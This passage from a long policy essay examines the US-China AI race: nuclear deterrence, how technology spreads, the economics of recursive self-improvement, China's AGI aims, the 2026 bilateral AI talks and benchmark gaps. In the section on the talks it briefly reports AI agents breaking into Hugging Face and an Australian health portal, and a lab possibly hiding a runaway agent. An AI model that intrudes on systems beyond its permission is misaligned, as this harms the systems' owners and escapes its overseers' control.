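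Fearon is right that unknown inventions are no basis for confidently predicting victory, since they might help the defender just as much. But the same uncertainty weakens his conclusion, which he sometimes calls likely and sometimes certain. A general in 1900 could not have listed the ways to survive a nuclear attack, and Fearon's list of countermeasures may look just as incomplete after a century's worth of invention.

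His argument about what leaders would dare to do is stronger. A president who ordered the strike would be staking American cities on untested AI. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* makes the same point about a fast takeoff and adds that armed forces take far longer to adopt new technology than laboratories take to invent it.

Pimpale (2026) gives a more specific reply to Fearon that needs no unknown inventions. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would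 have the advantage.

Pimpale thinks a country with such savings could afford radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would need much smaller warheads, which might cut an attack's death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one.

His numbers don't support the reversal. He forecasts that AI could cut costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. The remaining savings would have to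 come from factory work, materials and parts. Pimpale does expect parts to become cheaper, because research and testing account for much of the price of a satellite component.

Pimpale's longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that the plan would also take two to five years after a country gained a sufficient AI lead. Its rival would see the satellites going up and could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI or seek a treaty. Pimpale warns that sabotage would work only if it came early, and that the leader would have little reason to sign a treaty that helped only its rival. But his cost comparison concerns missiles and the vehicles that launch them, and interceptors could not stop a bomb hidden in a shipping container.

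### Why inventing a technology may matter less than using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding disputes the explanation political scientists have often given for the rise of great powers, which is that they lead in new industries. On that view, the first country to invent a technology earns exceptional profits from it and turns them into power. Ding believes instead that long-run growth comes from the spread of general-purpose technologies through many industries, according to Wellisz's summary in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024).

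A general-purpose technology keeps improving, is useful across the economy and becomes more valuable as people invent things that work with it. Electricity is the standard example. Ding notes in an earlier paper that the first dynamo practical for industry appeared in the 1870s, but electricity then spread gradually.

Ding's main historical comparison is with how America overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. He credits machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, while the usual account credits new industries such as chemicals. American manufacturers adopted machine tools widely and used them to produce standard parts in large numbers, which raised productivity across many industries. America became the world's strongest economy without needing to lead in chemical research.

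The same could happen with AI. Suppose one country has the best model, which raises productivity by 30% in the fifth of its economy that uses it. Its rival has a weaker model, which raises productivity by 20% but is used in three-fifths of its economy. Overall productivity rises by 6% in the first country and 12% in the second.

This doesn't mean China would win. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most people assume. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers and companies as more focused on efficiency and adoption than on AGI. The two accounts can both be true, because a country can try hard to spread AI and still do it badly.

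Ding's evidence is strongest for technologies that people have to install and learn to use over decades. AGI could do some of that work itself, by writing the software that a hospital needs, training its staff and redesigning its procedures. But Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, and thousands of decisions by people who disagree about costs and priorities. Those people would slow the adoption of AGI, but perhaps not to the pace of electricity. Unlike electricity, AI can also already help to design better versions of itself.

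### Five contests and no finish line

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND argued in *The Real AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, July 2025) that the United States was competing with China in at least five ways. Their *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes America as narrowly ahead in the contest for AGI and in a much weaker position in the others.

| Contest | What is at stake | Their main concern about America |
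|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The most capable models, including AGI | China catches up through its own research and through theft |
| National security | AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Agencies buy slowly and lack early access to new models |
| The economy | AI throughout industry and services | China has moved ahead in manufacturing and industrial robots |
| Global technology | Whose chips, data centres and standards other countries use | American investors neglect poorer countries, where China offers cheap systems |
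| The race to the bottom | How far each side cuts corners on safety | Both sides are tempted to take dangerous risks |

Nobody should want to win the fifth contest, and there they recommend narrow cooperation with Beijing, beginning with sharing information about AI accidents and good safety practice. In the other four, they fear that America could build AGI first and still lose because China was better at using AI.

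Kahl took this further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), first published in Foreign Affairs. He thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in the most advanced services and Chinese companies lead in cheap models and in AI for machines and factories. He argues that Trump's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips made this split more likely.

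Keeping the contests separate makes more sense if AI remains one useful tool among many than if AGI can do most cognitive work. A country with AGI could use it to do the work of millions of engineers on its weapons, factories and exports, so a lead in the first contest could become a lead in the next three. Kahl and Mitre's view is therefore partly a prediction that AI will not become that capable soon, or that institutions will be slow to use it if it does.

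The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article, that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing, which ended the space race. They say a country could win a military AI race for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening the rival with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think American officials should say so if they mean any of these things by "winning".

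Arbel and Tokson also argue that moving fast helps the follower. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed everyone else that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson believe this also moved the contest towards algorithms, where China's shortage of chips mattered less.

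Arbel and Tokson concede that some technology spreads slowly. Western countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because both require expensive factories and skills learned on the job. They see AI knowledge as easier to copy, since it spreads through published papers, public services and researchers who change employers. But AI also runs on advanced chips, so a lead in AI is partly protected by the barriers they describe in chip-making.

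Like the Lowy Institute's commentary, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* compares AGI to the atomic bomb, on which America's monopoly lasted only four years. But Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of even two or three years could be decisive. Stronger evidence against a decisive lead is that the United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

Arbel and Tokson's argument is weaker when applied to superintelligence. They accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous and reply that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. That is a strong reason not to race, but here they give up the claim that being first would bring only small and temporary benefits.

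### How AI research by AI could widen a lead

The best reason to think a small lead could become decisive is recursive self-improvement, a process like the "intelligence recursion" that worries Hendrycks and Khoja. A lab whose AIs kept building better successors would move further ahead of a rival that still relied on human researchers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American lab would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

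This would also weaken Arbel and Tokson's point about copying. DeepSeek learned from o1 because OpenAI released it. A lab that used its best model only for its own research would reveal much less, and rivals would have to rely on spies.

Whether the lead grows depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this with a simple condition. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating by itself, with no additional people or computing power, if

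*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Each letter stands for the percentage effect of a 1% increase:

- *a* is the effect of better existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers find new improvements. It is low if the easy discoveries come first.
- *b* is the effect of more capable AI on that rate.
- *c* is the effect of better algorithms on what AI can do.

Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so progress slows unless the lab adds more people or chips. If AI becomes twice as useful in research and *b* rises to 1, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

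The total also determines how a lead changes over time. The table compares two hypothetical labs that follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. Each begins by improving its algorithms at a rate of 100% a year, and neither copies the other or adds resources. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's algorithms are than the follower's, with time measured from the leader's start.

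| Total feedback | After 6 months | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 1.8 times | 9 times |

If AI's improvements to itself feed back only weakly into further progress, the follower gradually closes the gap. If the feedback is exactly 1, the leader's relative advantage stays the same, and if it is stronger, a six-month lead becomes worth more and more. Arbel and Tokson say that rivals will catch up once they too have AI that improves itself, unless its returns are exponential. Their claim is reasonable if feedback is weak but false if it is strong.

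They doubt that the third case will occur because most technologies show diminishing returns, and because AI will eventually run short of chips, factories and electricity. The history of industries from farming to semiconductors supports their view. Cunningham and colleagues report that better technology has not by itself sustained progress in these industries, and that companies have needed ever more researchers to maintain the pace. But those industries had only the first effect, *a*, and recursive self-improvement adds the other two.

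### The evidence in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, which write and edit software on their own. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but it would need to become about four times as productive for progress to sustain itself.

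The gap is a poor basis for confidence. The 9% is a rough estimate based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, and the economists think the figure has been rising. Two of them called the paper's calibration "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The labs' own measures suggest that AI already does much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company moved from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing whole files. It reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. That is a large change, but it doesn't measure how much AI contributes to research progress. An engineer might let AI write a thousand lines and still make the decision that determines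 whether the experiment works. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish better measures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

Tests outside the labs show AI contributing less to discovery. METR based one test on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speedup. Each further 1% took contributors about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

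Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest a way to reconcile the two kinds of evidence. They compare an AI agent to a robot that can reach only the apples on the lower branches. It can pick many apples quickly, but the total then stops growing until the robot can reach higher. A burst of progress could therefore end well before superintelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues describe several other limits. Better AI researchers may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, for good data, or for people to choose the most promising ideas. AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at anything else. A lab could then pull far ahead on tests of AI research while its country gained little in weapons design or manufacturing.

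But a lead can widen even if the loop never sustains itself. The threshold is for a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of computing power, but companies are adding both. This fits Anthropic's argument that a lead in computing power widens by itself. It is also a reason to prefer chip controls to simply racing, because a lab's speed would depend on hardware its rival might be unable to buy.

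### What follows for deterrence

The four meanings of "deter" look different if AI leads grow slowly than if they can open up in months.

| | Gradual leads | Sudden leads |
|---|---|---|
| Dissuasion | China can live with second place, so it has little reason to give up | China might give up if it were far behind, but would otherwise have its strongest reason to sprint |
| Denial | Chip controls buy time, but knowledge spreads and China may catch up | A delay of a few months before the jump could decide who makes it |
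| Punishment | Nuclear threats work much as they do now | New threats become possible, but only once the leader has built the weapons |
| Bargaining | Cheating for a few months gains little, so an agreement is easier to keep | The leader sees little reason to sign, and the follower little reason to trust it |

If leads are gradual, coming second would be unpleasant but survivable, and declaring a race would have little value as a deterrent. America would do better to spread AI through its economy and armed forces, keep its nuclear weapons secure and negotiate with China over the dangers they share. Fearon considers terrorists with AI-designed diseases a greater danger than a Chinese superweapon, and thinks both governments could have an interest in stopping them.

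If leads come suddenly, the case for an American lead is much stronger, but a rival also has more reason to attack before America gets ahead. Even then, a sudden advance in software would take time to become military power. Suppose an American lab made a breakthrough and Washington then needed two years to build the satellites, drones and interceptors that Pimpale describes. If a Chinese lab made the same breakthrough six months later, China would have 18 months to design countermeasures with equally good AI. If the Chinese lab took more than two years, China would have to rely on weaker AI and the simpler precautions on Fearon's list. An AI lead would therefore be decisive only if it lasted and the rival failed to protect its weapons in the meantime.

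Governments have to choose policies before they know what kind of AI lead to expect. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Sullivan and Feldman recommended in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that officials plan for the most likely future and test their policies against more dangerous ones. For the United States, better protection for nuclear command systems would pass that test because it guards against a sudden Chinese lead and is still useful if none appears. The same reasoning applies to China, and making its submarines harder to find reduces what the United States could achieve by force if it had the lead.

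## Whether China is racing, and how it responds to American pressure

Advocates and critics of an American race both rely on assumptions about China. Advocates assume that China is trying to build AGI, since otherwise the United States would have no rival to beat. Critics who fear provoking China assume that its effort depends partly on American policy, since otherwise American restraint would not slow it. Either assumption could be wrong. China might want AI mainly for its factories, or it might want AGI so badly that American policy makes no difference.

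People in China may also want different things. For example, a company can aim for AGI while the government pays for robots in car factories. A country can also want AGI without racing to build it.

### The evidence that Beijing has other priorities

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They reported that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and wanted AI to raise productivity and help the economy move away from cheap exports.

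The order of events supports the view that China is not racing to AGI. In 2024 the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that came close to the best Western ones. The government then stepped up its efforts to get businesses to use AI, through an initiative called "AI+", when it would have been natural to put its money into AGI. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for 70% use of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government racing to AGI would more likely set targets for training clusters or model capabilities.

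Officials were still measuring success this way in 2026. Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, told a conference in Beijing that more than 30% of large manufacturers now used AI. He put the size of the AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan ($180 billion), according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. But an industry official would be expected to talk about industry, and the armed forces do not publish comparable figures.

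Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also point to a 2024 resolution on economic reform, which Xi and other members of the Politburo drafted. It led to a law in April 2025 that promised private companies stronger rights. They think the reforms, if they succeed, could move China away from state-led innovation. But a freer private sector is compatible with a race, since the AGI programme the USCC proposed would also have relied on private companies.

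Chinese leaders have repeatedly called for cooperation. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, and in July Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity". Such calls are easy to make, and a country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down or shares what it knows. Work on domestic rules is better evidence of concern about risk, because rules impose costs on Chinese companies. When the essay was written, the State Council had been preparing a general AI law since 2023 but had not produced one.

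Ó hÉigeartaigh's research also found that most of the people who tell the race story have American ties. He and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". Who tells the story helps explain how it spread, but is weak evidence about Chinese intentions. If China were racing in secret, Americans would still be the ones to raise the alarm, and Chinese officials would still deny it. The finding about American ties is more useful as a reason not to count every American speech about the race as separate evidence that the race exists.

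### The evidence that China wants AGI too

Some Chinese executives say as plainly as Altman does that AGI is their goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025 Alibaba announced it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. In September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence.

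Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke therefore go too far when they say that only American companies are in the race. Their argument is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. Still, Chinese chief executives, like American ones, have reason to make grand promises, because such promises attract investors and engineers.

The Communist Party's leaders have used similar language. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". ChatGPT had been released five months earlier, so the Politburo may have meant chatbots. Always translating the phrase as "AGI" may make Chinese policy look more like American policy than it is.

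Chinese state spending also fits more than one explanation. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone planned to spend. Wei said officials would use the fund to draw in private investment. The fund is small for a crash programme, but it leaves out local subsidies, cheap electricity and the much larger sums the state has put into semiconductors.

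Wei also said his ministry was preparing for technologies including brain-inspired AI and "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave. Researchers who doubt that chatbots will lead to AGI often prefer these approaches. China could therefore pursue AGI without building the enormous training clusters that American analysts look for.

There is less evidence of a military AGI programme. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who follows Chinese policy, wrote in The Cairo Review in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army wanted AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Both can be right, because an army can speed up its decisions without AGI.

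Public statements cannot rule out a secret project. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that China has one. If outsiders would notice such a project 70% of the time, seeing no sign of it should lower the estimate to about 7%, but if they would notice it 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 15%. A project the size of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide, but a small team with borrowed computing power would not.

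The evidence is also getting old. The claim that Chinese advisers doubt AGI is imminent dates from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Also in 2025, Triolo wrote that Beijing knew about the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. Since then, an American president has said more than once that whoever wins the contest "wins". Even if Chinese leaders were relaxed about AGI in 2025, they may not be now.

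The evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants AI used widely, wants to depend less on American technology, and lets its companies pursue AGI if they wish. The premise that China will try to build AGI is therefore partly true, but there is little public evidence that Beijing is directing a national race to build it first.

### What would count as a response to American pressure

An American move could discourage China, provoke it or leave its plans unchanged. Each response would leave different evidence, but other causes can produce the same evidence.

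| Response | What it would look like | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dissuasion | Beijing stops funding the most advanced models, or labs that could continue give up on AGI | A shortage of chips that holds back labs that still want to compete |
| Provocation | New money, greater secrecy or a national AGI project that would not have come without the American move | Plans that Beijing had already made |
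| Indifference | Budgets and targets stay on course whatever Washington does | A response that takes years to appear |

The first major American move was the chip controls of October 2022. They may have provoked the Politburo's statement about general AI six months later, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between, and governments everywhere were taking more interest in AI. Nobody can separate the two causes from the dates alone. The controls did not create China's ambition to lead the world in AI, which goes back to its 2017 plan.

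The USCC's call for an AGI programme in November 2024 seems a better test, because it was an open declaration of a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign in 2025 of major Chinese investment in a similar project. This counts against the idea that American talk of an AGI race is enough to provoke one. It is weak evidence of what effect a real American programme would have, though, because no administration has carried out the recommendation.

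China has clearly used trade policy to respond to American chip controls. The Biden administration tightened the controls in December 2024, and the next day Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. The ban came so quickly that it is hard to think of another cause. Triolo also counts China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths as retaliation for chip controls, but those came during a tariff war, which explains them at least as well. Withholding minerals is a way to hurt the United States, and does not show that China sped up its work on AGI.

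Li announced his plan for governing AI three days after Trump published the Action Plan in July 2025, and the AI+ targets followed in August. Chinese officials must have drafted most of both documents before they saw the American strategy. China therefore seems to have been indifferent to that strategy, although Li may have welcomed the contrast between the two announcements.

Washington has also loosened its controls at times, and China's response helps to test whether American pressure drives its behaviour. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration reversed its April ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*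 (2026). This suggests that China was not building its own chips only because it could not buy American ones.

Beijing may have wanted independence from American chips all along. Or the earlier controls may have convinced it that Washington could cut off the supply again at any time, in which case they are still pushing China toward independence even though Washington has loosened them. Chinese buyers may also have wanted a better chip than the H200, which is second-tier. Bessent has a reason to stress the low demand, because it makes the sales look harmless.

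The latest controls came on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

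Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) noted that the controls had reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models within weeks. Alibaba and Tencent told investors that Chinese labs would have to rely more on domestic chips. Wu said that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. Alibaba must have prepared for this before the new rule, since nobody moves a large training run to different hardware in a few days. The slowdown is evidence of denial rather than dissuasion, because the labs had fewer means but kept trying.

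Beijing has also proposed export controls of its own, on Chinese AI tools that can hack computers and that were trained on sensitive data. A foreign ministry spokesman nevertheless complained on 4 December of a "technological iron curtain".

In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná (2026) describes this pattern as a kind of security dilemma. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese progress then persuades Washington that it needs tighter restrictions. Given where it was published, the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to read than of what Beijing thinks. But the history of the chip controls fits the description well, and Paraná accepts that Chinese advances also drive the cycle.

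In these episodes, China retaliated in trade and pushed harder for Chinese chips. None of them shows China giving up because America was ahead, and there is no visible sign that China started a national AGI project in response. An American race might still provoke one, but nothing Washington has done so far has properly tested that.

### The AI talks of 2026

Advocates of an American lead can answer that strength was supposed to make China negotiate, not give up, and in 2026 the two governments did agree to hold regular talks on AI. They had already held one round in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president.

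Trump visited Beijing in May, and the two sides agreed to set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the May summit and a second in September with an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, but does not specify what each contributed.

The two countries' trade negotiators held their own first dialogue on AI in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the dialogue took place within the existing trade talks, Yicai reported in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The American side proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

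At the summit of 23–25 September, the leaders approved a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's name for the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But Chinese officials and newspapers kept calling it artificial intelligence.

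The two governments differed over more than the dialogue's name. In Paraná's account of the Chinese version, the leaders said that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing could thus present the talks as a step towards partnership, while Washington presented them as a safety measure that did not restrict competition.

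Neither government said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Of the analysts who spoke to VOA, Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

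Triolo pointed out that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. If an American lab could keep a runaway agent secret from the US government, the government couldn't tell China about it. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

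On 10 November Bessent set out a broader agenda in a speech at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York. He hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said cooperation should be the main theme of the relationship, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

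Sharing test methods would go further than the incident channel, which helps only after something has gone wrong. After the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

The Commerce Department announced its new chip controls six days after Bessent's speech, and three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump had put off tougher limits, telling reporters it would be unwise to insult China just before he arrived. Xi greeted him at the airport, and in its account of their meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI.

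The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not run major military operations by itself. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but set no limits on military systems. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, or how either side would check that the other was complying.

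Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the 2026 understanding covers far more kinds of military action but is less definite.

*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke in the same week of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". United Daily News reported that the two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The 2026 summits produced a forum, a channel without agreed rules, and a spoken promise about military AI.

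### Whether an American lead brought about the talks

The best evidence that pressure brings agreement comes from the meeting in Shenzhen, where Xi responded warmly to Trump even though new export controls had just come into force. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", and she saw Xi's warmth as a way to do that.

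But she was explaining why Xi wanted good relations with Trump, not why he agreed to talk about AI safety. China could also apply pressure by restoring its limits on rare earths, and its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end later in November. Trump's decision to delay tougher chip limits suggests that the White House, too, was making concessions to keep the talks going.

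At least four explanations fit the talks, and they can all be partly true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| An American lead made Beijing willing to deal | China negotiated while it was behind and under tighter chip controls | Beijing had asked for cooperation on AI risks long before |
| China had become too strong to ignore | Washington proposed the alert system and wanted to know about Chinese incidents | Trump still says that America is ahead "by a lot" |
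| Both governments fear accidents | In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian health portal | They have no agreed rules for reporting such incidents |
| AI became part of the trade talks | The same officials led both, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 | They could have added a different subject |

The public record does not show Beijing accepting anything it had previously refused, which suggests that American strength did not force an agreement. China had already discussed AI with the Biden administration in 2024, and its leaders had kept calling for cooperation, so the dialogue gave them what they had asked for. The United States proposed the incident channel, but there is no sign that Beijing had ever resisted one. Xi had already made Biden a narrower promise on human control of weapons two years earlier.

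The talks would have been fairly likely under any of the four explanations, so they are weak evidence for any one over the others. Suppose an analyst is 50% confident that an American lead makes Beijing more willing to negotiate. If the talks had a 60% chance of happening if that is true and a 50% chance if it is false, they should raise the analyst's confidence only to about 55%.

A shared fear of accidents is just as hard to prove. The timing fits, since the two governments agreed on an incident channel two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July. But a frightened government would presumably start by making its own companies report such incidents. American companies have made mostly voluntary promises, and Trump rejects any rule that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Officials can also set up such a channel because it is easy and makes a summit look successful.

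Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows, VOA reports. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

McGuire's point can support opposite policies. Aschenbrenner could reply that America should therefore extend its lead until China stops hoping to catch up, and then offer a deal. But an American president that far ahead might want a deal even less than Trump does now. A lead helps in bargaining only if it makes China more willing to make concessions without making Washington less willing to make any in return. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, agreement depends less on who is ahead than on whether each side expects the other to hold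 back.

McGuire and Triolo still see some value in the talks. McGuire thinks they could help each government understand the dangers of advanced AI and build some confidence. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before the trade truce expires. The United States could test its leverage more clearly there by offering to relax particular chip controls in return for something China has so far withheld, such as mandatory incident reports from its AI companies. If Beijing accepted, it would be making its first such concession. If it refused and relied more on Huawei's chips, the controls would look less like a bargaining tool and more like a way to deny China chips.

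## How large the American lead is and whether it can be kept

Denying China chips works only if the United States leads in something China needs and cannot get another way. The size of the American lead depends on the measure. The United States is some months ahead in AI model quality and much further ahead in computing power, but it trails China in new electricity supply and factory robots.

### Model performance

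In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated, in five fields including hacking, software and mathematics. It used a method from school exams to estimate both how able the models were and how hard the tasks were. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older.

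DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, because the company chose different tests. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and the best American model in the comparison scored 96%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and the American model 78%. Private tests are a better guide because developers can prepare for public ones. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many labs buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before it had the results.

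Other estimates cover different models, skills and dates. Epoch AI compares the best models from each country on its index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills, and it warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports another Epoch AI comparison, for the autumn.

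| Source | What it compares | How far China trails |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | The best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
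| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI also reports a four-month lag for 2026, but that is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, regardless of country, so a closed Chinese model would be grouped with ChatGPT. The length of the lag also depends on how it is defined. The open models trailed by 8 index points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best models gain about 14 points a year, which would make the lag about seven months instead of four.

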